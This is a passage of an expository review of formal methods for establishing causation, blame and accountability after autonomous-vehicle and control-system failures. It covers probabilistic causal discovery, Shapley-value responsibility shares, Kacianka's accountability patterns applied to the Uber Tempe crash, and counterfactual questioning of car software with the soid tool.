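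The researchers tested the new ranking on 1,500 crashes in LiteRacer and a second simulator, MetaDrive, with 10 to 14 obstacles in each scene. It consistently needed fewer simulation runs than the old ranking. Since a crash can have several sufficient sets, they also scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how early it covered all of them. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles and tied in the other, but its scores ranged only from 0.19 to 0.46. The researchers did not test whether the explanations help anyone repair a controller or settle a dispute.

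The ranking is more meaningful than the numbers, which depend on the unit of length. An obstacle that had to move one metre has degree 0.5, or 0.23 if the investigator measures in feet. The old degree is not quite the special case the paper describes, in which distance is the number of obstacles changed. An obstacle that could have prevented the crash by itself would get $1/(1+1) = 1/2$ instead of 1, although the order of the obstacles would stay the same.

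The smallest change that would prevent a crash may not be the one someone should have made. Suppose a van was parked legally and a truck illegally, and a car would have missed both if the van had stood 20 centimetres further from the lane or the truck had stood two metres further back. The van would get the higher degree. As in the June paper, the model has no variable for the people who parked the vehicles.

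### When the same situation can turn out differently

Both obstacle studies assume that a repeated simulation always gives the same result. If gusts of wind or sensor noise can change the outcome, an investigator can no longer expect to show that a crash would not have happened without some event, and may be able to show only that it would have been less likely.

Halpern suggested handling chance by putting all the randomness into the exogenous variables and keeping the equations deterministic. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, object that this makes it hard to reason about control actions whose own effects are random. They use Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Roughly, it requires that the cause and effect both occurred, and that the effect was more likely with the cause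 than without it when certain other factors are held fixed.

The model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. The chain has no loops, since causation cannot be circular. In a small example, a car in a valley has to drive up a mountain. After the first step, noise puts it in either a slow state or a fast state, each with probability 0.5. It fails to reach the top with probability 0.69 from the slow state and 0.3 from the fast state. The probability of entering the slow state and then failing is $0.5 \times 0.69 = 0.345$, while the probability of failing without passing through the slow state is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, the slow state is a cause of the failure.

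This comparison includes how likely the car was to enter the slow state, which seems wrong for an investigation. If the car entered that state only one time in ten, the same calculation would give 0.069 against 0.27, and the slow state would no longer count as a cause. But it would be just as dangerous, and an investigator would already know that the car had been in it.

To find causes automatically, Rafieioskouei and colleagues turn the definition into constraints for an SMT solver, which works like the SAT solvers of the previous section but can also handle numbers. The unknown is the set of states that make up the cause. For every state $s$ that does not itself settle the outcome, an equation computes the probability of failure, $p_s$, from the states that may follow it:

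$$p_s = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, p_{s'}.$$

Here $P(s, s')$ is the probability of going from $s$ to $s'$. Similar equations give the two probabilities in the comparison, and the solver searches for a set of states that makes the first greater than the second. Every calculation ends because the chain has no loops.

Large chains make this slow, so the researchers also group similar states together, such as those with nearly the same position and speed. Each group has a range of probabilities rather than a single value. The program accepts a cause only if the lowest probability of failure with it exceeds the highest without it, which guarantees that it is also a cause in the full chain. If no group qualifies, the program splits one and tries again. In the valley example, the group containing the slow state did not qualify at first, because its lowest probability was 0.1 and the highest without it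 was 0.15. Splitting that group into three put the slow state in a group of its own and gave the same 0.345 against 0.15 as before. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) had used the same idea for systems without chance.

The tests used the valley car, a simulated lunar lander and the autopilot of a simulated F-16 fighter jet. The table gives average times over ten runs, with groups split where their range of probabilities was widest.

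| System | States | Full chain | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 192 | 0.09 s | 0.21 s |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 10 s |
| Valley car | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| F-16, reaching a speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, reaching an altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

Grouping reduced the longest calculation from more than two and a half hours to under seven minutes. The F-16 took longer than the lander despite having fewer states because its chains had more steps and fewer branches.

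In one F-16 case, the jet had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet without exceeding its safety limits. The program identified as the cause of failure a state in which turbulence had carried the jet to 1,293 feet. From there, failure was certain, because the autopilot corrected the fast climb so sharply that the jet exceeded its G-force limit. In a similar state at 1,241 feet, the probability of failure was only 0.19. The program's output lists only values for altitude, speed, angles and G-force, and the researchers had to work out for themselves that the sharp correction explained the failure.

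The simulators originally had no randomness, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues added noise and chose the probabilities at random. The running times are therefore informative, but the causes are weak evidence about real aircraft. The chains include physical quantities and control commands, but no people or organisations, such as pilots or manufacturers.

Investigators often have no reliable probabilities. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) defines two kinds of causal claim that don't need them. An action "certainly causes" an effect if it is a cause under every possible reaction by the environment, and "possibly causes" it if it is a cause under at least one. Suppose a robot moves into two risky places in turn, either of which may leave it vulnerable to interference, and is vulnerable at the end. If nobody knows which move made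 it vulnerable, each possibly caused the problem and neither certainly did. This is less informative than a probability, but an expert witness could defend it without inventing numbers. The example includes the robot as an agent but not its owner or maker.

### Dividing responsibility among several vehicles

In a crash between vehicles, each driver or controller could have acted differently. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides responsibility among the vehicles with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for giving each member of a group a share of what the group achieves.

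The method first divides the road into cells about the size of a vehicle. At each step, a vehicle can go straight ahead, move ahead to the left or right, or stop. For each moment before the crash and each group of vehicles, the calculation assumes that the group takes the safest available actions while the others do what they really did, and that all the vehicles drive as safely as possible from the next moment on. The computer works out the probability of a crash in each case and adds up the results over all the moments.

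A vehicle's Shapley value is the reduction in crash probability when it joins the safe group, averaged over every possible order in which the vehicles could join one at a time. Niu and colleagues scale these values to add up to 1 and call the result a "degree of responsibility", but unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, it is a share.

They modelled three crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They describe these as instances from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but the document they cite classifies common situations before crashes, so the three are best understood as typical crashes rather than particular real ones.

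| Crash | Shares | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian who is standing still; a second car drives alongside | First car 1, second car 0 | 3.00 s |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle; an SUV is in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 88.49 s |
| An SUV leaving a gas station merges into a truck's path | SUV 1, truck 0 | 1.55 s |

In the second crash, either the car or the motorcycle could have avoided the collision by stopping. Whichever joins the safe group first therefore gets all the credit, and since each comes first in half of the orders, they split the credit equally. This would surprise many lawyers, because traffic law generally expects a driver making a U-turn to give way. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the law and social norms.

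The third result depends heavily on which actions the model includes. The truck gets 0 because its only option in the model is to continue in its lane. If it could have slowed down in time, as the motorcycle could, it would presumably have received a share too. The calculation also assumes that every maneuver succeeds, although real drivers skid and misjudge distances.

The number of possible groups doubles with each added vehicle, so the researchers propose considering a vehicle only if it could have made the crash less likely by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. This shortcut is essentially the but-for test, so it would drop both vehicles in a case like Alice and Bob's.

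The method models each vehicle as a single agent, so it cannot divide responsibility between a driver and the driving software. It treats the pedestrian only as an obstacle and omits manufacturers and other organisations.

### Shares based on the power to prevent harm

The Shapley value is also a power index, a measure of how often one member's support turns a losing group into a winning one. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) applies it to any system in which different actors control different choices. A group of actors wins if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not occur. The test assumes that actors outside the group repeat their recorded choices as long as events follow the real run. Once events depart from that run, the "pessimistic" version assumes that the outsiders do whatever they can to bring about the harm.

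In one example, Rebeca fits a window with ordinary glass instead of rock-proof glass. Ada then throws a rock and breaks it before Julia has decided whether to throw one. Rebeca could have saved the window alone by fitting rock-proof glass. Ada could not have guaranteed its safety alone, because Julia might still have thrown a rock, but the two of them could have saved it together. Each person's Shapley value is the fraction of the six orders in which the three can join a group where that person's arrival first makes the group able to save the window.

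| Order of joining | Who makes the group win |
|---|---|
| Ada, Julia, Rebeca | Julia |
| Ada, Rebeca, Julia | Rebeca |
| Julia, Ada, Rebeca | Ada |
| Julia, Rebeca, Ada | Rebeca |
| Rebeca, Ada, Julia | Rebeca |
| Rebeca, Julia, Ada | Rebeca |

Rebeca is decisive in four of the six orders, so her share is $2/3$, while Ada and Julia get $1/6$ each.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives a very different answer. Let $N$ be 1 if the glass is ordinary, $A$ be 1 if Ada throws, and $J$ be 1 if Julia throws. The window breaks if $N \land (A \lor J)$. The actual values are $N = 1$, $A = 1$ and $J = 0$. Changing either $N$ or $A$ alone to 0 would save the window, so Rebeca's choice and Ada's throw both have degree 1. Julia threw nothing, so she has degree 0.

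Julia's share of $1/6$ comes entirely from the assumption that she would have thrown a rock if Ada had not. That assumption may be sensible for an engineer who wants a system to be safe whatever its parts do, but it is a poor reason to blame Julia. Baier and colleagues also describe an "optimistic" version, in which everyone cooperates once events depart from what actually happened. In that version, Julia would have left the window alone, so either Ada or Rebeca could have saved it. They would each get $1/2$, and Julia would get nothing.

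The shares always add up to 1, so they also don't show whether a party could have prevented the harm alone. Each party's Shapley value is $1/2$ in both the taxi collision and Alice and Bob's collision, although either party could have prevented the first alone and neither could have prevented the second alone. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 for each failure in the taxi and $1/2$ for each fault in Alice and Bob's collision.

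Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) argue for the Shapley value in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*. The older degree depends only on the smallest group in which a factor is decisive, so it ranks a factor that is decisive in one small group above one that is decisive in hundreds of slightly larger groups. The Shapley value counts every group in which a factor is decisive. Calculating it exactly is hard in general, but the 2024 method's running time grows exponentially only with the number of actors, not the number of states. A dispute among five parties has only 32 groups to check.

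People appear in these papers mainly in small examples like the window. In the 2024 method, the actors are parts of a program, values of its variables or individual actions, and the 2025 paper assigns responsibility to states of the system. Mathematically, an actor could also be a driver or a company, if the modeller can list the choices each one controlled. A manufacturer is in much the same position as Rebeca, who made her choice before anyone threw a rock.

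A group can have the power to prevent harm without knowing how to use it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) therefore holds a group responsible in the "strategic" sense only if, at some point in the real run, it had a plan that would have prevented the harm in every situation it could not tell apart from the real one. A railway operator who could have diverted a train but had no way of knowing which track was closed would not be responsible in this sense. The calculation still leaves out what anyone was supposed to do, so Rebeca gets two thirds of the responsibility whether she had promised to fit rock-proof glass or the owner had asked for ordinary glass.

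## From cause to responsibility and accountability

Most people would blame Rebeca for the broken window if she had promised rock-proof glass, but not if the owner had asked for ordinary glass. Her choice of glass helped cause the damage in both cases, so to assign responsibility, an investigator also has to know what each person was supposed to do.

### Commitments

Kacianka represents this as a commitment. A variable's range contains everything an actor could do, and the commitment is the subset of that range that a law, contract, role or promise binds the actor to. Rebeca could fit ordinary glass ($N = 1$) or rock-proof glass ($N = 0$). If she promised rock-proof glass, her commitment would be $C_N = \{0\}$, while an order for ordinary glass would make it $C_N = \{1\}$.

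An actor is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The actor's action is a cause of the outcome.
- The actor had a commitment to act in a way that would have prevented the outcome, or in a way that would bring it about.
- The actor could choose freely.

Kacianka acknowledges that philosophers dispute the last condition, but considers responsibility without choice meaningless. It excuses the taxi driver who faints at the wheel.

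If nobody defined a commitment beforehand, the investigator asks what a normal, law-abiding person would have done. This is a weaker basis for blame, because whoever decides what was normal already knows how the accident ended. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead compares an autonomous agent with the possible versions of it that would be best and worst at reaching an intended event.

Being responsible does not always mean deserving blame. The table gives Kacianka's four cases, all of which assume that the action was a cause.

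| Outcome | Did the actor keep the commitment? | What acting otherwise would have done | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Yes | Breaking the commitment could have prevented it | No blame |
| Unwanted | No | Keeping the commitment would have prevented it | Blame |
| Wanted | Yes | Breaking the commitment would have spoiled it | No special praise |
| Wanted | No | Keeping the commitment would have spoiled it | Praise |

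For example, suppose that of the two firms on the river, firm A has a permit to release up to 100 kilograms of pollutant and firm B has no permit.

| Lethal threshold | A releases | B releases | Fish | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 100 kg | 60 kg | Die | B is to blame |
| 80 kg | 100 kg | 0 kg | Die | Nobody is to blame |
| 80 kg | 100 kg | −40 kg | Live | B deserves praise |

In the first row, both releases are causes, but A stayed within its permit and B did not. In the last row, B removed 40 kilograms that it had no duty to remove, and without its help the fish would have died.

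The middle row is the most troubling, because everyone obeys the rules and the fish die anyway. Kacianka treats this as a design error that someone should have found before issuing the permits. The model could also include the agency that issued the permits, which would give the public someone to question. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), which concerns AI agents, assigns to institutions whatever responsibility the individual parties do not bear. The shares then add up to 1, but someone still has to work out which institution should be held accountable.

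Kacianka's rule for blame is flawed because it requires that keeping the commitment would have prevented the harm, which is the but-for test again. Read literally, the rule means that neither Alice nor Bob is to blame for their collision. Kacianka does not apply it literally, since in the thesis Suzy is to blame for breaking the bottle even when Billy's rock is right behind hers. The rule makes more sense if the investigator uses the full test for actual causes here too, and counts parts of causes as well as whole ones.

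Billy also broke a commitment by throwing a rock, but he is not responsible for the bottle breaking because his throw did not cause it. This is reasonable as long as nobody takes it to mean that he did nothing wrong, since a driver who speeds past a school can get a fine even without hitting anyone.

Commitments also matter when people fail to act. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing groups of autonomous software agents, uses a separate variable for each required intervention that nobody made. A model of the Tempe crash could likewise include a variable for the supervisors' failure to watch Vasquez's video.

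### What the actor knew

A person can cause harm and break a rule without having had any way to foresee the result. Chockler and Halpern therefore distinguish the degree of responsibility from the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over all the situations $s$ that the actor considered possible beforehand:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s \Pr(s) \times \text{responsibility in } s.$$

In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has degree of blame $\frac{1}{10} \times 1 + \frac{9}{10} \times 0 = \frac{1}{10}$.

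The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of this side effect, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the side effect is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use what the person knew before acting, what the person should have known, or what the person believed afterwards. Uber would have struggled to claim ignorance in the Tempe case, because it had trained its safety drivers to expect people to cross outside crosswalks.

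Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what else the person could have done and at what cost. They first calculate how much more likely the harm $\varphi$ was under the chosen action $a$ than under an alternative $a'$:

$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a) - \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a')\bigr).$$

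They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the person more:

$$\text{blameworthiness} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an action, and $N$ is larger than any cost. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no cost, someone who doesn't pull it has blameworthiness $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for the sixth death and $1 - 1 = 0$ for the other five. If pulling the lever would injure whoever pulls it, at a cost of 5, blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to $0.8 \times \frac{10 - 5}{10} = 0.4$ with $N = 10$, and to 0.76 with $N = 100$.

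Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective. It represents how much a cost should excuse, which the parties to a dispute often disagree about. A company that had skipped an expensive safety measure would argue for a small $N$, and the victim's family for a large one.

The two measures can disagree when several people are at fault. If Alice knew that Bob would run the red light, her texting made no difference to the chance of a crash, so her blameworthiness is 0, but Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for her is $1/2$. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise this problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each has very little blameworthiness, even though together they could have saved the fish. To handle such cases, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, calculate the group's blameworthiness and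 divide it among the members with the Shapley value.

Neither measure includes intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it separately, roughly by asking whether the person would still have acted if the action had no effect on the outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for that death under their formula, but did not intend it.

### Handing over power

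Accountability usually begins when one party gives another the power to do something. Kacianka models an actor's power as the range of values the actor's variable can take, a narrow definition questioned in a later section. A transfer of power adds part of one actor's range to another's and may also extend the recipient's commitment.

For example, firm A could pass 40 kilograms of its permit to firm B, leaving A with 60. Suppose they still release 100 and 60 kilograms, and 120 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Both firms have now broken their commitments. If A alone had kept to its permit, the river would have received 120 kilograms, and if B alone had done so, it would have received 140. The fish would have died in either case. Each firm can therefore argue that its excess made no difference, although the fish would have lived if both had obeyed their permits. The argument fails if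 the investigator compares each firm's release with zero, which the permits also allow. Kacianka's definition does not specify which permitted value to use.

Delegation can transfer a capability entirely, as when someone hands over a tool, or share it, as when a manager authorises an employee to give orders but can usually still give them too. An actor who hands over everything has no causal influence left and, according to Kacianka, can no longer be responsible for the effects. A company could exploit this by delegating every dangerous decision to a contractor. Including the decision to delegate as a variable in the model can prevent this, because choosing a reckless contractor then becomes a possible cause.

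### Four definitions of accountability

In Kacianka's thesis, an accountability relation consists of an agent who has power, a principal who restricts that power, a duty to report and a possible sanction. Particular definitions of accountability add their own requirements, including a causal pattern that the model must contain. Kacianka compares four definitions but does not claim the list is complete.

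| Definition | Causal pattern | Reporting duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindberg | Principal's action → agent's action → effect | Explain when the principal asks | For failing to explain |
| Bovens | Same as Lindberg | Report regularly | For the conduct itself |
| Hall | Belief in being evaluated → agent's action → effect | None | None |
| RACI | Accountable person and consultants → discussion → agent's action → effect → informed people | Part of the causal pattern | Not specified |

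Lindberg's definition of accountability and that of Bovens (2007, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*) have the same causal pattern but can lead to different results. Suppose a manufacturer fully explains to a regulator how its defective brake killed someone. Under Bovens's definition, the regulator can still penalise the manufacturer for the defect. Under the strict form of Lindberg's, the manufacturer has done what accountability requires, and any penalty for the defect needs some other basis.

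The third definition, from psychological research by Angela Hall and colleagues, concerns whether people *feel* accountable. It needs no principal, since people may behave better if they merely believe that someone might check on them. Speed cameras work partly this way. Kacianka points out that a system could satisfy this definition without recording anything, provided its users did not know. A fake camera might therefore make a safety driver more attentive, but it would be useless to an investigator after a crash.

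Companies use RACI to clarify who is responsible for doing a task, which one person is accountable for it, who is consulted beforehand and who is informed afterwards. The accountable person can also veto the agent's decision, which adds an arrow in the causal model from that person straight to the effect. Kacianka imagines a version of the river example in which firm B's chief executive consults experts about an operator's plans. If the executive overrides the operator and sets the amount of pollutant, the operator no longer influences the river and is not responsible for what happens to the fish.

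Other people could draw these patterns differently. In their 2021 paper, Kacianka and Pretschner drew Lindberg's pattern with arrows running to the principal, who learns about the agent's action and its effects, and none running back. In the thesis a year later, the principal influences the agent. A system could match one drawing but not the other, even though both represent the same definition.

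The group also changed its view of who can be an agent. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, treated the Uber car as the agent, its video and logs as its account, and the grounding of Uber's fleet as the sanction. They ruled out machines only as principals, because nobody can sue a machine. The thesis requires the agent, as well as the principal, to be a person or organisation. This seems better, because grounding the fleet penalises Uber but not the car.

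### The five-step check

To find out whether an agent is accountable under one of these definitions, Kacianka goes through five steps:

1. Find the agent and, if the definition requires one, the principal in the model. If either is missing, the answer is no.
2. Compare the model's causal links with the required pattern. If they do not match, the answer is no.
3. Check the reporting duty. If the agent does not have the required duty, the answer is no.
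4. Check the sanction. If the principal has no means of imposing the one required, the answer is no.
5. Otherwise, the answer is yes.

For example, an arsonist who acts alone fails step 1 of Lindberg's definition because the model contains no principal. In another case, a fire chief orders a firefighter to start controlled burns, which changes the firefighter's commitment from dropping no matches to dropping them. The firefighter must wear a body camera and will go to jail for starting fires without permission or without the camera on. The chief's order influences the firefighter's action, which influences the fire, so Kacianka considers this relation accountable in Lindberg's sense.

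Only the first two steps use the causal model, and the second requires judgment. A real system will contain extra variables between the agent and the effect, and there is no general method for deciding whether the system still matches the pattern. Kacianka would have liked a formal proof, but considers it enough if people find the similarity convincing. The other steps require reading contracts, statutes and company rules. The procedure is therefore a checklist for people, which a computer could not complete by itself.

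### The model of the Tempe crash

Kacianka's model of the Tempe crash has eight endogenous variables. Four are movements: the safety driver's steering, the software's steering, the car's resulting trajectory and the pedestrian's path. Two more are how hard Volvo's emergency brake slows the car and whether the car hits the pedestrian. The last two are Uber's and Volvo's contributions to the control software, each a long list of program settings. One of Uber's settings switches off Volvo's brake, and another improves the software's object detection.

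The thesis identifies three causal chains that lead to the collision:

- Uber → software → trajectory → collision
- Volvo → emergency brake → trajectory → collision
- Safety driver → trajectory → collision

There is also a chain from Uber through the emergency brake, which the 2021 paper lists and which explains what happened to Volvo's contribution.

A true-or-false version is enough to show the reasoning. Let $I = 1$ if Uber's software has the improved detection, $X = 1$ if Uber has switched off Volvo's brake, $V = 1$ if that brake works, and $D = 1$ if the driver brakes or steers in time. Treating the pedestrian's path as fixed, the remaining equations are

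$$S = I, \qquad E = V \land \neg X, \qquad T = S \lor E \lor D, \qquad H = \neg T.$$

The software ($S$), the emergency brake ($E$) and the driver can each change the trajectory ($T$) in time to prevent the collision ($H$). On the night of the crash, $I = 0$, $X = 1$, $V = 1$ and $D = 0$.

| What changes | $S$ | $E$ | $D$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uber's software has better detection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
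| Uber leaves Volvo's brake on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver acts in time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Volvo's brake is defective | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Uber's choices and the driver's inaction all pass the but-for test. The simulations by Uber and Volvo support the rows about detection and the brake, although Volvo's car did not avoid the pedestrian in every run.

Volvo is excluded because its brake worked and Uber had switched it off. Kacianka gives only the second reason, which is not quite enough. If the brake had been defective as well as switched off, neither repairing it nor switching it on would have prevented the crash alone, but doing both would have. Under the 2015 definition of an actual cause, the two faults would then be a cause together, and Volvo's defect would be part of that cause.

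The 2021 paper also rules out Volvo as a cause, but its equations do not support that conclusion. It represents everything Uber did with a single variable $U$. In the crash it works through, $U = 0$, which means that Uber's software does not react, but also that Uber has not switched off Volvo's brake. The paper sets Volvo's variable to 0 as well, meaning the brake is not enabled. Changing that value to 1 would prevent the collision, which makes Volvo a cause. The thesis avoids this problem by giving Uber separate settings for the two decisions.

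The next step is to compare the causes with the commitments. The driver had to avoid any collision she could, and she was not watching the road, so Kacianka holds her responsible. Uber had a commitment to make its car safe. It is open to interpretation whether switching off Volvo's brake broke that commitment, because the automated driving needed the brake off and switching it off would have been reasonable if Uber's software had worked. Kacianka still finds Uber responsible, partly because it seemed to have used too few sensors to detect a pedestrian reliably. The NTSB's timeline does not support that explanation, because it shows that the sensors detected Herzberg but the software misclassified her.

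### How the driver's controls change the finding

Kacianka considers three ways of connecting the safety driver to the car.

| Driver's controls | Who could have changed the outcome | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly on the trajectory | Uber and the driver | Ambiguous |
| Pass through the software | Uber, and the driver unless the software overrides her | Uber, if its software always has the last word |
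| Have no effect | Uber | Uber |

Vasquez could take control at any moment, so the first row describes the real car. Kacianka suggests removing the ambiguity by changing the design, for example by disconnecting the driver. That would make a court's work easier, but it would remove a chance to prevent a crash. Two parties can also both be accountable for the same event, as the taxi driver and the brake manufacturer were. The 2021 paper notes that a company might find the ambiguity attractive, because with a person in the loop, the machine can make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable.

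None of the designs satisfies Lindberg's definition, because the model has no principal acting on an agent. Kacianka meets this formal requirement by adding a variable for "society" with an arrow to Uber, but society as a whole cannot ask Uber for a document. Arizona would be a better principal, since it allowed the tests. Uber would then probably fail step 3 of the check, because Arizona did not require it to submit a safety plan.

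One could also treat Uber as the principal and Vasquez as the agent, with an arrow from Uber's instructions to her behavior. Uber had video of her at work and had fired other drivers for using their phones, so she was probably accountable to it in Lindberg's sense. Bovens's definition requires regular reporting, and video that supervisors rarely watched hardly satisfies that. The check can show that a company has the right to question its drivers, but not that it does.

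### Comparison with the official findings

The NTSB also concluded that the driver and Uber had contributed to the crash. In Kacianka's model, Uber is responsible for its detection software and perhaps for switching off the brake, but the contributing factors the NTSB identified at Uber all concerned management, such as poor oversight of drivers. The model cannot reproduce these findings because it includes "management decisions" only as an exogenous variable, which cannot be a cause. Adding endogenous variables for driver supervision and the second operator would help, if someone could estimate the effect of supervision.

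The model omits Arizona's oversight, which the NTSB listed as a factor. Kacianka mentions managers and road planners as possible additions, and stresses that different models suit different purposes. But anyone who used this model to decide whom to question would miss the state officials.

The model includes the pedestrian, but Kacianka excludes her as a cause, arguing that she had no reasonable alternative because she had only one of the three lanes left to cross and could reasonably rely on the car to see her. This confuses causation with responsibility. The car would not have hit her if she had crossed elsewhere, so her crossing passes the but-for test, and the NTSB listed it among the factors. One can accept this without blaming her. Whether she should have crossed there, and whether a pedestrian may rely on drivers to stop, are questions about commitments. Kacianka's definition was meant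 to keep these questions separate from causation, and it would have been better to follow it here.

### Proving that someone had no influence

Causal models are most convincing when used to show that someone is not accountable. An actor must have caused an event to be accountable for it, so proving that the actor had no influence rules out accountability under any of the definitions. If the driver's controls have no effect, the equation for the trajectory becomes $T = S \lor E$. Setting $D$ to 1 then changes nothing, and the collision still happens. The driver is then effectively a passenger and cannot be accountable for how the car steers or brakes.

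This proof requires much less information than a finding of responsibility. If no chain of arrows leads from an actor to the event, the actor is cleared regardless of the equations or what happened that day. Kacianka notes that software can detect such independence, even in fairly large models. Volvo's case is different because a chain does lead from Volvo to the collision. Volvo is excluded because of the settings at the time, and it could well be a cause in another crash with the brake switched on.

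As before, the proof can fail because the modeller left out an arrow. A passenger without a steering wheel might still have blocked a sensor with luggage or told the car to drive through a flooded street. Anyone who relies on the proof should be prepared to justify every omitted arrow, and the opposing side should look for one that belongs in the model.

Designers can run the same checks before they build the system. Following Kacianka and Pretschner, they choose an event, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and identify the people and companies that could be accountable for it. They then choose a definition of accountability and look for its pattern in the model. If the pattern is missing, they change the design. The analysis can also help them decide what to log, which a later section covers.

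The definition has to suit the system. For example, RACI requires a discussion before the action, which is impossible when a car has one second to brake. In the river example, a check before anyone issued the permits would have shown that firm A could kill the fish without breaking a rule. For a car, it might show that the design relies on a driver to prevent crashes but gives nobody the job of making sure the driver is watching. Kacianka has not tried the method in a real development project and names teaching it to developers as a major obstacle, since few know causal modeling or theories of accountability.

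## Questioning the control software after a crash

In Kacianka's model of the Tempe crash, the modeller has to write an equation for how the car's software responds. An investigator who has the software can derive the response from the code instead, since a program determines what it will do for every input. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this called soid, short for "SMT-based Oracle for Investigating Decisions". Its design follows the cross-examination of a witness. A lawyer asks what a driver did and what the driver would have done in other circumstances, and uses each answer to choose the next question. With soid, an investigator can put the same kinds of question to the car's program.

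### Turning a program into a formula

An ordinary run of a program uses one set of inputs and follows one path through the code, so testing shows only what happens for the inputs somebody tried. Symbolic execution runs the program with symbols in place of some inputs. Whenever it reaches an "if" that could go either way, it follows both branches and records the condition for each.

Take an invented program that decides whether a car should enter an intersection. Its inputs are another car's turn signal, $s$ (left, right or none), and that car's distance from the intersection in metres, $d$. If the other car is signalling right, the program moves its own car forward. Otherwise it does so only if the other car is more than 20 metres away. With $m = 1$ for moving and $m = 0$ for staying still, symbolic execution finds three paths:

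$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pi = {} & (s = \text{right} \land m = 1)\\
& \lor (s \neq \text{right} \land d > 20 \land m = 1)\\
& \lor (s \neq \text{right} \land d \leq 20 \land m = 0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula $\Pi$ describes everything this program can do.

The next step uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. It can also prove that a statement always holds by searching for exceptions and proving there are none. The proof covers every value in a range, including those no tester would have thought to try.

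### What the car would or might have done

Suppose the car entered the intersection and hit the other car, which was signalling right but went straight on. The log records a right signal and a distance of 12 metres, so the logged facts become the formula

$$F = (s = \text{right} \land d = 12).$$

The investigator first asks whether the program decided to move. The solver checks whether $(F \land \Pi) \rightarrow m = 1$ always holds, where the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". It does, because of the first path. This rules out the possibility that the program decided to stay still but the brakes failed, so the question is useful even if it seems obvious.

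The investigator then relaxes one fact, for example by allowing any turn signal while keeping the distance at 12 metres. Let $\varphi$ be the relaxed description and $\beta$ the behavior in question. Two kinds of counterfactual question are possible:

- **Would** the car have done $\beta$ in every such case? The answer is yes if $(\varphi \land \neg F \land \Pi) \rightarrow \beta$ is true for all values.
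- **Might** the car have done $\beta$ in at least one such case? The answer is yes if $\varphi \land \neg F \land \Pi \land \beta$ is true for some values.

The term $\neg F$ excludes what really happened, so the answer concerns only the alternatives. The second formula is equivalent to the one in the paper but shorter.

If the investigator asks whether the car would have moved whatever the signal, the solver returns "no" with a counterexample in which there is no signal, the distance is 12 metres and the car stays still ($m = 0$). If the distance may also vary from 10 to 30 metres, the car might have moved and might have stayed still, so neither "would have moved" nor "would have stayed still" holds. The investigator adds each answer to a list of proven facts, uses it to choose the next question, and decides when to stop. The investigator also judges whether anyone was to blame.

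A "would" statement is true if no case fits its description, so an investigator who mistakenly asked about a distance both below 5 and above 10 metres could "prove" that the car would have done anything. The investigator can detect the mistake by also asking whether the car might have done it, because the answer will be no.

An investigator can use soid to establish what the program would have decided, but not what would have happened next. Everything before the chosen moment stays as it was, and nothing outside the program changes afterwards. With Uber's code and logs, such a tool might have shown whether the software would have ordered hard braking had it classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact. To determine whether the car would then have missed her, an investigator would have to calculate or simulate its speed and braking distance separately.

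### Three drivers and one crash

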